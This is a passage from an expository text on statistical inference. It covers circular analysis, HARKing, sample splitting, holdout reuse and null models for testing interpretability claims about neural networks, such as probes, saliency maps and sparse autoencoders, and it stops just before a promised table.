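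Defenders of preregistration reply that its purpose is to let readers see which analyses were chosen before the results were known, not to guarantee a good test. In *Pre-registration is a Game Changer* (2021), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn answer a similar criticism by comparing preregistration to random assignment, which is also neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science but is still extremely useful. Mahale published his plan and reported both the planned comparisons and the breakdowns, so readers can tell that he did not choose the comparisons to suit his conclusion, and can judge for themselves why the breakdowns are better.

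The reply refutes the claim that preregistration is worthless, but by its own account a registered result can still be misleading. It also doesn't settle whether a single planned test is the best use of a dataset. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) writes that one preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. The multilevel models he recommends elsewhere don't require researchers to pick a single comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying an agent's whole analysis in its instructions would prevent selection, but would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful for exploring.

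An analysis plan protects a test only if the researcher makes the plan before seeing the data. The sentiment researcher has already searched her reviews, so registering a plan now to test her favourite feature on them would not help. She could instead register a plan to test it on reviews she has not looked at.

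## Testing a hypothesis on data that did not suggest it

The sentiment researcher needs new reviews because any feature she picked using the old ones will look more predictive there than it is. Suppose she measures 1,000 features on 100 reviews, and each feature's true correlation with the star rating is zero. The measured correlations will typically differ from zero by about 0.1, and the largest will be about 0.32. A correlation that large would have a p-value of about 0.001 if she had tested only that feature. If she then measures the same feature on 100 new reviews, its expected correlation is zero.

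The researcher chose the feature for its high correlation, which chance had raised in the first sample. In the second sample, chance is as likely to lower the correlation as to raise it. The bump at 750 GeV disappeared in new data for the same reason.

Selecting features for their strong results tends to exaggerate real effects, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose a feature's true correlation is 0.2, and the researcher keeps only features with p below 0.001. With 100 reviews, that requires a measured correlation of at least 0.32. The feature will pass about 9 percent of the time. When it does, its measured correlation will average about 0.37, nearly twice the true value, but on new reviews it will average 0.2.

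### Circular analysis

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use "double dipping" to mean selecting what to analyse and then analysing it with the same data. This is harmless only if, when there is no effect, the selection would be unrelated to the result. They read all 134 papers on functional brain imaging that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42 percent) and could not tell for another 20, which gave too little detail. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular part and the distortion may be small.

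The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can also be very large. In one experiment, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scans to select the voxels in one brain region that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, where guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the whole analysis with random numbers in place of the scans.

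| Data | What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy, voxels selected using all runs | Accuracy, voxels selected without the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Kind of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Brain scans | Task | Above 90% | About 50% |
| Random numbers | Either | Above 90% | About 50% |

The even runs had already helped to choose the voxels, so splitting the data into odd and even runs did not provide a proper test. The selection favoured voxels whose random fluctuations agreed in both halves. After the error was corrected, the result for objects was smaller but still significant, and the result for tasks disappeared.

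Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it can produce false positives even when the selection was corrected for multiple comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper family-wise correction, and then used the same data to compare A with B inside it. The difference was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected. Some voxels at the edge of the region had passed the selection threshold only because noise had raised their activity in condition A.

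Selection can also happen when researchers divide data into groups. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, then group the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the busy ones less active. Noise alone would produce this pattern, since some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first measurement happened to be low.

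### Correlations that were too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, became suspicious of published results because of their size. No measurement is perfectly repeatable, and this limits how strongly two measurements can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

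Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for activity in a voxel, so even if a trait and a brain region were perfectly related, the observed correlation should average no more than about 0.75. Yet one study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one region and distress at being left out of a game. Another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

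They asked the researchers behind 55 such articles how they had chosen their voxels, and 53 answered. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, then used the same scans to report the correlation in those voxels. These articles supplied most of the correlations that exceeded the limit.

Selecting correlations and measuring their strength on the same data can produce strong correlations from noise. Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and kept the voxels that correlated positively with an invented trait at p below 0.01. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so every voxel they kept was strongly correlated with the trait. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station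 in Alaska.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, replied that the criticism was overstated and wrongly cast suspicion on sound methods for finding active regions. They pointed out that brain-imaging researchers already knew to account for multiple testing. Much of this dispute comes from confusing whether a correlation exists with how strong it is. A properly corrected search can establish that a correlation exists somewhere in the brain. Vul and colleagues accept this in principle, although they doubt that all the studies corrected properly. But such a search cannot establish how strong the correlation is, and the strikingly high correlations were a large part of why these studies attracted attention.

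Vul and colleagues recommend either choosing the voxels without looking at the trait scores, or choosing them from half the scans and measuring the correlation in the other half.

### Does it matter which came first?

The advice to use new data seems to imply that evidence can support a hypothesis less if somebody thought of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether this is true. They say that a hypothesis predicts evidence if it came first, and accommodates evidence if somebody designed it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

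Opponents of predictivism hold that how well evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on which came first. The formula for P(A | C) used earlier to assess abduction has no term for when the hypothesis was proposed. If two researchers have the same hypothesis and the same data, it seems odd that the data should support the hypothesis more for one of them because she thought of it earlier.

John Worrall defends a version of this view in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He argues that how well evidence confirms a theory depends on what the evidence was used for, not on which came first. Suppose a theory says that two quantities are related by a straight line but leaves the line's slope and height open. A researcher can use any two points to fix them, so those two points cannot count in favour of the straight line. A third point that falls on the line can, even if she has known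 about it for years. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers usually distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first, while others have since distinguished them by how the hypothesis was constructed.

The philosopher Patrick Maher offered a well-known argument for predictivism. In his example, a woman watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for toss 100. Another woman writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, and her first 99 turn out to be correct. If the two lists are identical, the hypothesis and the evidence are the same in both cases, but almost everyone would bet on the final entry if it came from the second woman and not if it came from the first.

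A guesser would get all 99 tosses right with probability 1/2⁹⁹, so the second woman's correct predictions multiply the odds that she can somehow foresee the tosses by about 6 × 10²⁹. Even if those odds began at one in a billion billion, she can almost certainly foresee them. The first woman's list does not change the odds that she can, because anyone can copy down results after the tosses.

This argument shows that a successful prediction is evidence about the predictor's method. If we already knew how each woman had made her list, we would learn nothing more from the timing. Worrall concludes that Maher has found no scientifically significant role for time order, and that Maher's account is best read as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own. Another philosopher, Marc Lange, thinks the example is appealing because the sequence is arbitrary. If the 99 tosses had alternated between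 heads and tails, people would expect the pattern to continue even if somebody had noticed it only afterwards.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a hypothesis to fit data already in hand, is a bad method only when it does not guard against overfitting. A hypothesis is overfitted when it fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. If ten points lie roughly along a line, a curve with ten adjustable terms can pass through all of them exactly, but it will probably be far from the next point. A researcher who penalises complicated curves may do as well as one who predicts. But someone who sees only the finished curve cannot tell whether the researcher did this, so a successful prediction helps reassure them that the curve is not overfitted.

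The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a hypothesis only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have gone worse for the hypothesis had the hypothesis been false. When someone searches 1,000 unrelated features, the best correlation reaches 0.32 more than 40 percent of the time, so reaching it is a weak test. A single feature chosen in advance would reach 0.32 by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. Mayo accepts that a hypothesis drawn from the data can still pass a severe test. For example, a teacher who averages her students' marks and announces the class average takes her claim entirely from the data, yet the test is as severe as possible because she could not have got that average if the claim were false.

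These accounts differ on what evidential support is, but they lead to the same advice for the sentiment researcher. Her hypothesis resembles the arbitrary sequence of tosses more than the alternating one, because she took it from the top of a ranked list and has little reason to believe it apart from its fit. The date matters to other people mainly as a sign of how she chose the hypothesis. If they know the whole search, as the ATLAS physicists did, they can correct for it. Otherwise, a test on new data addresses the same problem without requiring anyone to reconstruct the search. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, distinguish inferring a phenomenon from data from inferring a theory from phenomena. She is making the first kind of inference, to which the warning about overfitting applies most directly.

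### Presenting an afterthought as a prediction

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting a hypothesis as if the researcher had held it before seeing the results. A hypothesis written to fit a study's results cannot fail in that study, but readers will think it could have. They may then accept a chance pattern as a confirmed theory, and they never learn about the hypotheses that did fail.

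Rubin partly defends HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. In *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017), he distinguishes three things researchers do without disclosing them: constructing a hypothesis from the results, finding one in the existing literature after seeing the results, and leaving out a hypothesis that the results did not support. He argues that each does more harm in some conditions than in others. For instance, a hypothesis already in the literature was not derived from the new results, so those results can still test it. Readers can also judge whether a hypothesis follows from a theory, regardless of when the researcher thought of it.

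That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the date itself matters, but it is less convincing when the researcher has many results and a large literature to choose from. If she has 1,000 correlations and can search decades of published theories, she will probably find an old hypothesis to match one of them. She then chose the hypothesis because of her data, even though it was first proposed without them. Readers can assess the theory themselves, but they cannot know how many other results she looked at unless she tells them. Saying openly that she found the hypothesis after seeing the results takes little effort and removes Kerr's main objection.

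### Splitting the sample

A researcher who cannot collect new data can set aside part of her existing data before looking at any of it. With sample splitting, she searches a random half in any way she likes, writes down the hypotheses she wants to test, and tests them on the other half. She needs to correct for multiple testing only across the hypotheses she tests on the held-out half, however many she considered in the first. She does not need to know which analyses she might have run on different data, because the held-out half played no part in choosing them. Selecting hypotheses on the first half also does not exaggerate the estimates from the held-out half.

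Testing on half the reviews reduces statistical power. If a test on all the reviews would detect a certain effect 80 percent of the time with a cut-off of 0.05, the same test on half of them would detect it only 51 percent of the time.

The loss is also substantial in a large search. With all her reviews and a cut-off of 0.00005, the sentiment researcher finds about ten of her 100 real features and fewer than two false ones. Suppose she instead searches half the reviews with a cut-off of 0.05. About 51 real features and 1,633 false ones will pass. If she tests those on the other half with a cut-off of 0.001, the expected number of false positives is again 1.6, but she will find only about five real features. It is therefore better to correct for the number of tests on the full data when a researcher can list every test in advance. Splitting is worth the loss when she can't list them, as is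 usual in exploratory work, or when she wants an unbiased estimate of how large an effect is.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data because every example contributes to both fitting and testing, though never in the same round. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, fits her model on four, and tests it on the fifth. She repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the five results.

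This average describes a procedure, not a particular hypothesis, because each round may select different features. It is also valid only if she does every step that uses the ratings within the rounds. If she first picks the 20 features that best predict the rating in all the reviews and then cross-validates a model built on those 20, she repeats the error in the brain-scan example. She also can't treat the five results as separate experiments, because any two rounds share most of their training data.

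### How a test set wears out

Held-out data are fully reliable only for the first test. If a researcher tests a model on them, dislikes the result and changes the model, the revised model depends partly on the held-out data. After many rounds of testing and revision, she has searched the held-out data much as she searched the original data, though more slowly.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show that a holdout set can give misleading results if it has already been used to choose variables. They generated 10,000 variables and a random label for each of 20,000 examples, so no classifier could do better than 50 percent on new data. An imaginary analyst put half the examples in a training set and half in a holdout set. She kept the variables whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a low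 threshold in each. She then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into one classifier. It scored over 63 percent on both sets, but about 50 percent on new data.

The analyst used the holdout set to confirm each variable, which looks careful, but about 500 of 10,000 useless variables will pass such a check by chance. Their holdout correlations with the label average only about 0.015. Added together, the 500 variables contribute about 7.6 towards the correct label, against random variation of √500, or about 22. A normally distributed quantity whose mean is a third of its standard deviation above zero is positive about 63 percent of the time, which is the classifier's apparent accuracy. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have prevented this, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the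 final classifier.

### A reusable holdout

One solution is to limit how much the analyst can learn from the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between her and the data. She can examine the training set freely. When she wants to check something, she submits a quantity that has a value between 0 and 1 for each example, such as whether a classifier labels it correctly. The algorithm begins with a threshold T and a budget B, and does the following for each question:

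1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It calculates the average of the quantity on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than T, plus a little random noise, it returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

If the average on the training data is close to the average on the holdout set, the analyst learns only that the two are close. If not, she gets the holdout average with random noise added, and a budget limits how many of these corrections she can get. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Because each answer hardly depends on any single example, it also tells her little about the chance patterns in this particular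 holdout set, so she can't fit her next model to them.

Let m be the number of questions, τ the largest error she will tolerate, and β the probability that some answer exceeds it. The algorithm keeps its guarantee if the size of the holdout set is at least a constant times

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of questions, m, can be enormous because it appears only inside a logarithm. Only the training results that turn out to be wrong use up the holdout set.

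The constants in the proof's bounds are large, however. With 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5 percent chance of failure and a budget of ten, the bounds require about 17 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their simulation, with less noise than the proof requires. The algorithm still estimated the useless classifier's accuracy to within about four percentage points. When they made 20 of the 10,000 variables weakly informative, the analyst could still build a good classifier. The method therefore seems to work well beyond what the theory guarantees, at least on data this simple.

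A cruder version of the idea needs no added noise. Suppose a colleague keeps the holdout set and tells the researcher only whether each test passes or fails. By the time she chooses her tenth test, she has heard nine answers, so she could have arrived at no more than 2⁹ = 512 different tests. Over all ten rounds, there are at most 1,023 possible tests. A Bonferroni correction for 1,023 tests covers every path she might have taken, even though nobody can say what most of those tests would have been. Her cut-off becomes about 0.00005, much stricter than the 0.005 she could have used if she had fixed all ten tests in advance.

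### Reuse in image recognition

By this reasoning, image recognition research should have produced unreliable results. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared programs on a few public collections of labelled pictures, mainly ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They scored each new program on the same test images as its predecessors and built on whatever had scored best.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked how much damage this had done. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) defines overfitting to a test set as the gap between a program's accuracy on that set and its accuracy on the whole population of images the set was drawn from. To measure this gap, the team built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they ran existing programs on new images for both collections. Accuracy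 fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Overfitting through years of reusing the old test set would explain lower scores on the new one, but the latest programs should then have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most feedback. Instead, the ranking of the programs stayed almost exactly the same, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the programs handled even that small difference poorly.

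The size of the test set helps explain why reuse did so little harm. Researchers usually reported ImageNet results on 50,000 images. If 1,000 programs all had a true accuracy of 75 percent and their errors were independent, the best would score only about 0.6 percentage points too high, which is small compared with the progress of those years. With 100 test images, it would score about 14 points too high. The researchers also used the test images mostly to compare finished programs, whereas the analyst in the simulation used her holdout set to make 10,000 decisions about one classifier, and the small errors added up.

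These results are historical and concern image classifiers. Recht's team asked in 2018 whether other tasks, such as language modelling, would be as resilient. A good record on very large test sets is also weak evidence that a few hundred labelled examples would hold up as well.

### Choosing probes on one set and judging them on another

Interpretability researchers often have many methods to try on test sets that small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is one of the large evaluations that made researchers doubt that autoencoders are good at detecting known concepts. It used 113 tasks in which a probe had to answer a yes-or-no question from a language model's activations, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The researchers compared probes trained on autoencoder features with five kinds of probe trained on the original activations.

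With so many methods and settings, some autoencoder probe was bound to do well on each test set by luck. The researchers therefore used three sets of examples for each task. They trained the probes on the first, chose the best method using the second (the validation data), and scored only that method on the third. They did this once with ordinary probes alone and once with autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two final scores measures what a practitioner would gain from having autoencoders available.

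The researchers chose the best method by its score on validation data, so a poor method could win by luck and then do badly on the test. This meant that adding more methods could lower the test result. If they had chosen by test score, that could never have happened, because adding entries to a list cannot lower its maximum. In ordinary conditions, an autoencoder probe won on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. There was also no meaningful gain when the researchers made training examples scarce or made one answer much rarer than the other.

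The separation was imperfect. Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores across all the tasks to decide which autoencoders to include, which should have helped the autoencoders. They also worked at the layer where the ordinary probes did best, which may have helped the probes. Chance has little effect on averages over 113 tasks, so neither choice is likely to explain the result.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. In their own task-by-task comparison, autoencoder probes won on only 2.2 percent of datasets, so the earlier dataset may have been an exception. The earlier study may also have compared autoencoder probes with too weak an alternative. When the autoencoder probe could use every word of a text and the ordinary probe could use only the last, the autoencoder probe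 won 19.6 percent of the time. Adding an ordinary probe that could also use every word reduced that to 8.7 percent. The held-out scores were accurate in each case, but they are of limited use when the alternative is weak.

### Bias that the held-out data share

Some probes that passed the test had learned the wrong thing. One task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single autoencoder feature scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The held-out texts came from the same dataset and had the same quirk, so testing on them did not expose the problem.

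The reason is easy to see if we write each measured result as a sum:

result in the search data = true effect + shared bias + chance₁

result in the held-out data = true effect + shared bias + chance₂

Selection favours hypotheses with a large chance error in the original data (chance₁). The chance error in the held-out data (chance₂) is independent of the selection and averages zero, so testing on held-out data removes the advantage that came from chance. It does not remove the bias, which is the same in both sets of data. A larger held-out set makes chance₂ smaller, so the researcher becomes more certain of the sum of the true effect and the bias, but still can't tell how much each contributes. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" passed its test on held-out speeches because they shared the bias of the original data.

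To expose a shared bias, researchers need data from a source that lacks it. In another task, the probe had to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". One feature scored 0.99 on held-out sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the feature's score fell to 0.64. It responded to the English words but not at all to the French ones, so the label "living room feature" would have fit every sentence in the original dataset but not the translations.

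An earlier study found the same problem in people's descriptions of neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ten from each source that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

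Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, from a random direction in the model's activations, or from a random draw of sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons and in 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources of sentences. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, which is a reason to compare any such finding with one from a system that lacks the structure in question.

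Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. Each source covers so narrow a part of the language that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from its activations. The model also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest in any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. Finally, some readers see patterns more readily than others, and one reported about three times as many per set as another.

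Splitting the Quora questions in half and testing the hypothesis on the second half would not have exposed the illusion. That half would also have contained questions about songs, and they would probably have activated neuron 221 most strongly. The hypothesis that the neuron responds to questions about the meaning of songs predicts well which Quora questions activate it most, even though it is a poor description of the neuron.

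Some patterns held in all four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within any single source, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs they examined. It was true in all four sources for 1.9 percent of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce, but most of the patterns found in any one source did not hold in all four.

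Some researchers recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Others have since mixed sources from the start instead. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses The Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller ones, and reports that the texts that most activated each neuron came from at least two of them. It also acknowledges that a neuron could still look consistent if it reached its highest values only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose.

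Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade may have presented a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. New data would not remove this shared bias, because the known facts are true of every brain, so the same pattern will appear in every new set of scans.

Using several sources helps only with biases that differ between them. Bolukbasi and colleagues' four sources were almost entirely in English, so a feature tied to the English words "living room" could have looked consistent across all four.

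## Comparing results with a system that lacks the pattern

Readers in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study saw patterns as often for random directions, which nobody had any reason to think were special, as for neurons. Seeing a pattern was therefore weak evidence that a neuron had a special role. Reading more sentences would not have exposed this without the comparison to random directions.

A null model is a system or dataset built to resemble the real one but without the structure researchers are studying. They run their whole analysis on it, including every search and selection step. If the result is as strong as the original, the structure was not needed to produce it. The dead salmon served as a null model for brain scans, and a knockoff serves as one for a single variable.

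### A p-value from repeated null runs

A single null run may come out unusually high or low, so Méloux and colleagues recommend using many and calculating a Monte Carlo p-value. The researcher analyses the real system and B null models in the same way and gives each analysis a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. Then

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

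If none of the scores from 100 null runs is as large as the real score, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If four are as large, p is 0.0495, and if five are, it is 0.059.

The formula works because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real score is another draw from the same source as the null scores. Each of the B + 1 scores then has a probability of 1/(B + 1) of being the highest, including the real one. This doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, and it holds for any number of runs, though fewer runs make the test coarser. With 20 runs, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

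The coarseness matters when there are many tests. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 layers of the standard small BERT requires p below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null runs. For the sentiment researcher's 32,768 features, it would take more than 650,000. She can avoid needing so many by keeping only the highest score from each null run and comparing her real highest score with those, just as she could have recorded the smallest p-value from each shuffle of her labels. The whole search then counts as one test, and 100 runs can give a p-value as low as 0.0099.

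### Picking the real plot out of twenty

The score can also be a person's judgment of a plot. In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (2009), Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a test for plots named after the police lineup. The analyst makes 19 plots from null data, hides the real plot among them at random, and asks someone who has not seen the data which of the 20 looks most different. If the real data are no different from the null data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05, the same as beating 19 null runs in the Monte Carlo test.

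The sentiment researcher could use a lineup for the plot in which each feature is a point and one point is far above the diagonal. She would shuffle the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" 19 times and redraw the plot each time. Each redrawn plot would also contain 32,768 points, and the most extreme of them would be some distance from the diagonal by chance. If a colleague can't tell which plot is real, her outlier is probably no more remarkable than the extreme points in the shuffled plots. If he can, she should ask what he noticed, since it may not have been the outlier.

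An analyst who has already seen the real plot can't be the viewer, because she would recognise it. Buja and colleagues also suggested that analysts practise on plots made only from null data, to learn how much apparent structure chance can produce. Such practice might have helped the people in the charting experiment, whose reported insights were mostly false.

More viewers make the test stronger, but by less than one might expect. Suppose five people each see the real plot among 19 fresh null plots, and all five pick it. Each had a 1 in 20 chance of picking it by luck, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.05⁵, or about 3 in ten million. However, a plot that looks striking by chance will look striking to everyone. If all five viewers judge plots in exactly the same way, they show only that the real plot stands out from 95 null plots, so the p-value is 1/96, or about 0.01. The correct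 p-value lies between these two, depending on how differently people judge plots.

### Random weights and random tasks

An influential early use of null models in interpretability tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network classified an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflected what it had learned should have changed. Maps based on simple gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the upper layers became random.

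Adebayo and colleagues compared some of these maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. Such a map would highlight the outline of a bird even if the network had learned nothing, so a person who sees the outline may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and found that some methods still gave similar maps.

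John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the same network and changed the task. They wanted to know whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the network's activations or learns them from its own training examples. They assigned each word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be in category 7. No network represents these categories, so a probe can only learn them by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

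More flexible probes, with an extra layer of their own, learned the random categories almost as well as the real ones, so their high accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence about the network. The comparison could also change which layer looked best. In ELMo, an earlier language model, probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second.

### What different null models test

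Méloux and colleagues list several null models for neural networks. These null models differ in how much of the real system they keep, so the claims a result supports may depend on which null model it beats.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
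| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Random weights except in the embeddings | Also the learned list of numbers for each input word | Do the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Are individual neurons special, or would any set of axes do? |
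| A partly trained network | The architecture and the early part of training | Does the result depend on the later part of training? |

Shuffling labels is the weakest test in the table because it only rules out chance. If favourable reviews contain the word "excellent" more often, almost any activations that preserve the words will pass this test.

Randomly rotating a network's activations is a useful null model for claims about single neurons. Suppose a researcher finds that many neurons have a simple meaning. After the rotation, each new axis is a mixture of all the old neurons. If the new axes look just as meaningful, the researcher has no evidence that the neurons are special. But rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Rotating the weights in the same way as the activations gives exactly the same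 predictions, so the probe's accuracy won't change, no matter how well the network represents the property being probed.

If a pattern is equally strong in a partly trained network and the fully trained one, the network might have learned the property early. In that case, the pattern is real but cannot explain an ability that the network acquired later.

None of these comparisons requires training a new language model. Méloux and colleagues point out that several, including rotation and shuffled labels, take at most one extra run of the model over the texts, so the computation needed is seldom a good reason to skip them.

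### Three tests of probes

Méloux and colleagues tested three kinds of probe, comparing each trained network with 100 randomised ones to see how much difference a null model makes.

In the first test, the researchers trained probes to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from BERT's activations, averaged over each text. They used 1,000 sentences and ten rounds of cross-validation. At every layer, probes on the trained network did much better than guessing but were indistinguishable from probes on networks with random weights.

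A random network can do well at this task because its output still preserves information about the input. Each word gets its own set of numbers, and averaging them over a review leaves a rough record of the words in the review. A probe can then learn from its training examples that the numbers for "excellent" go with favourable reviews. The researcher might conclude that BERT understands sentiment when the probe itself learned most of the association between words and sentiment.

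The result leaves open whether BERT represents sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, although it never became significant. The probes also had only 900 training examples in each round for the 768 numbers in each averaged activation, so they probably overfitted. A larger sample might show a difference between the two kinds of network. Accuracy well above guessing was not enough to support a finding here, although many researchers would have reported it as one.

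In the second test, probes identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. The trained network did well in every layer compared with always guessing the most common part of speech, and it did best in the middle layers. Its advantage over random networks was much smaller and was significant only in the middle layers.

The trained network's early and late layers can contain information about parts of speech without doing better than random layers. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word "the" can label it correctly. The embeddings already carry that information, and it survives a pass through random layers. Comparison with the null model measures only what training adds to the information that any network would pass along, so a layer can score low even when a probe on it is very accurate.

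A better test of what the layers compute would use a property that a probe can't identify from each word alone. For example, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run", so a probe restricted to such words would work only if the network had taken the context into account.

The third test revisited an earlier finding that probes could predict the latitude and longitude of a place from a language model's activations for its name, which suggested that the model contained a kind of map. Méloux and colleagues repeated this with Pythia-160m, a small language model, but kept its trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. A probe using only the embeddings could predict about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones,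 and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among random networks.

That is strong evidence that the trained layers differ from random ones. The size of the figure, 25, reflects how little the random networks vary rather than how much better the trained one is. Méloux and colleagues also conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what is in its embeddings, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that. The random baseline had fallen from 0.45 to 0.38, so layers that only preserved the information in the embeddings would have beaten it. Showing that the trained layers add something would require comparing them directly with the embeddings.

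### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders seem to face a harder test than probes, because researchers don't specify what they should find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One had random weights with the same average and variance as the trained weights, another had such weights everywhere except in the embeddings, and the third was the model before training.

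They also made a version in which nothing could link the activations to the text. They took the trained network and replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word occurred, so "dog" had a different embedding at each appearance.

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which words in other texts had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and both did far better than features from the version with fresh random numbers, which scored close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues also found that several other standard measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for trained and random networks.

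The individual features make the reason clearer. For the largest model, Heap and colleagues published two randomly chosen features from every fourth layer. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, with a score of zero meaning that the feature is active on only one word. The table gives the averages of their published figures for the network before and after training.

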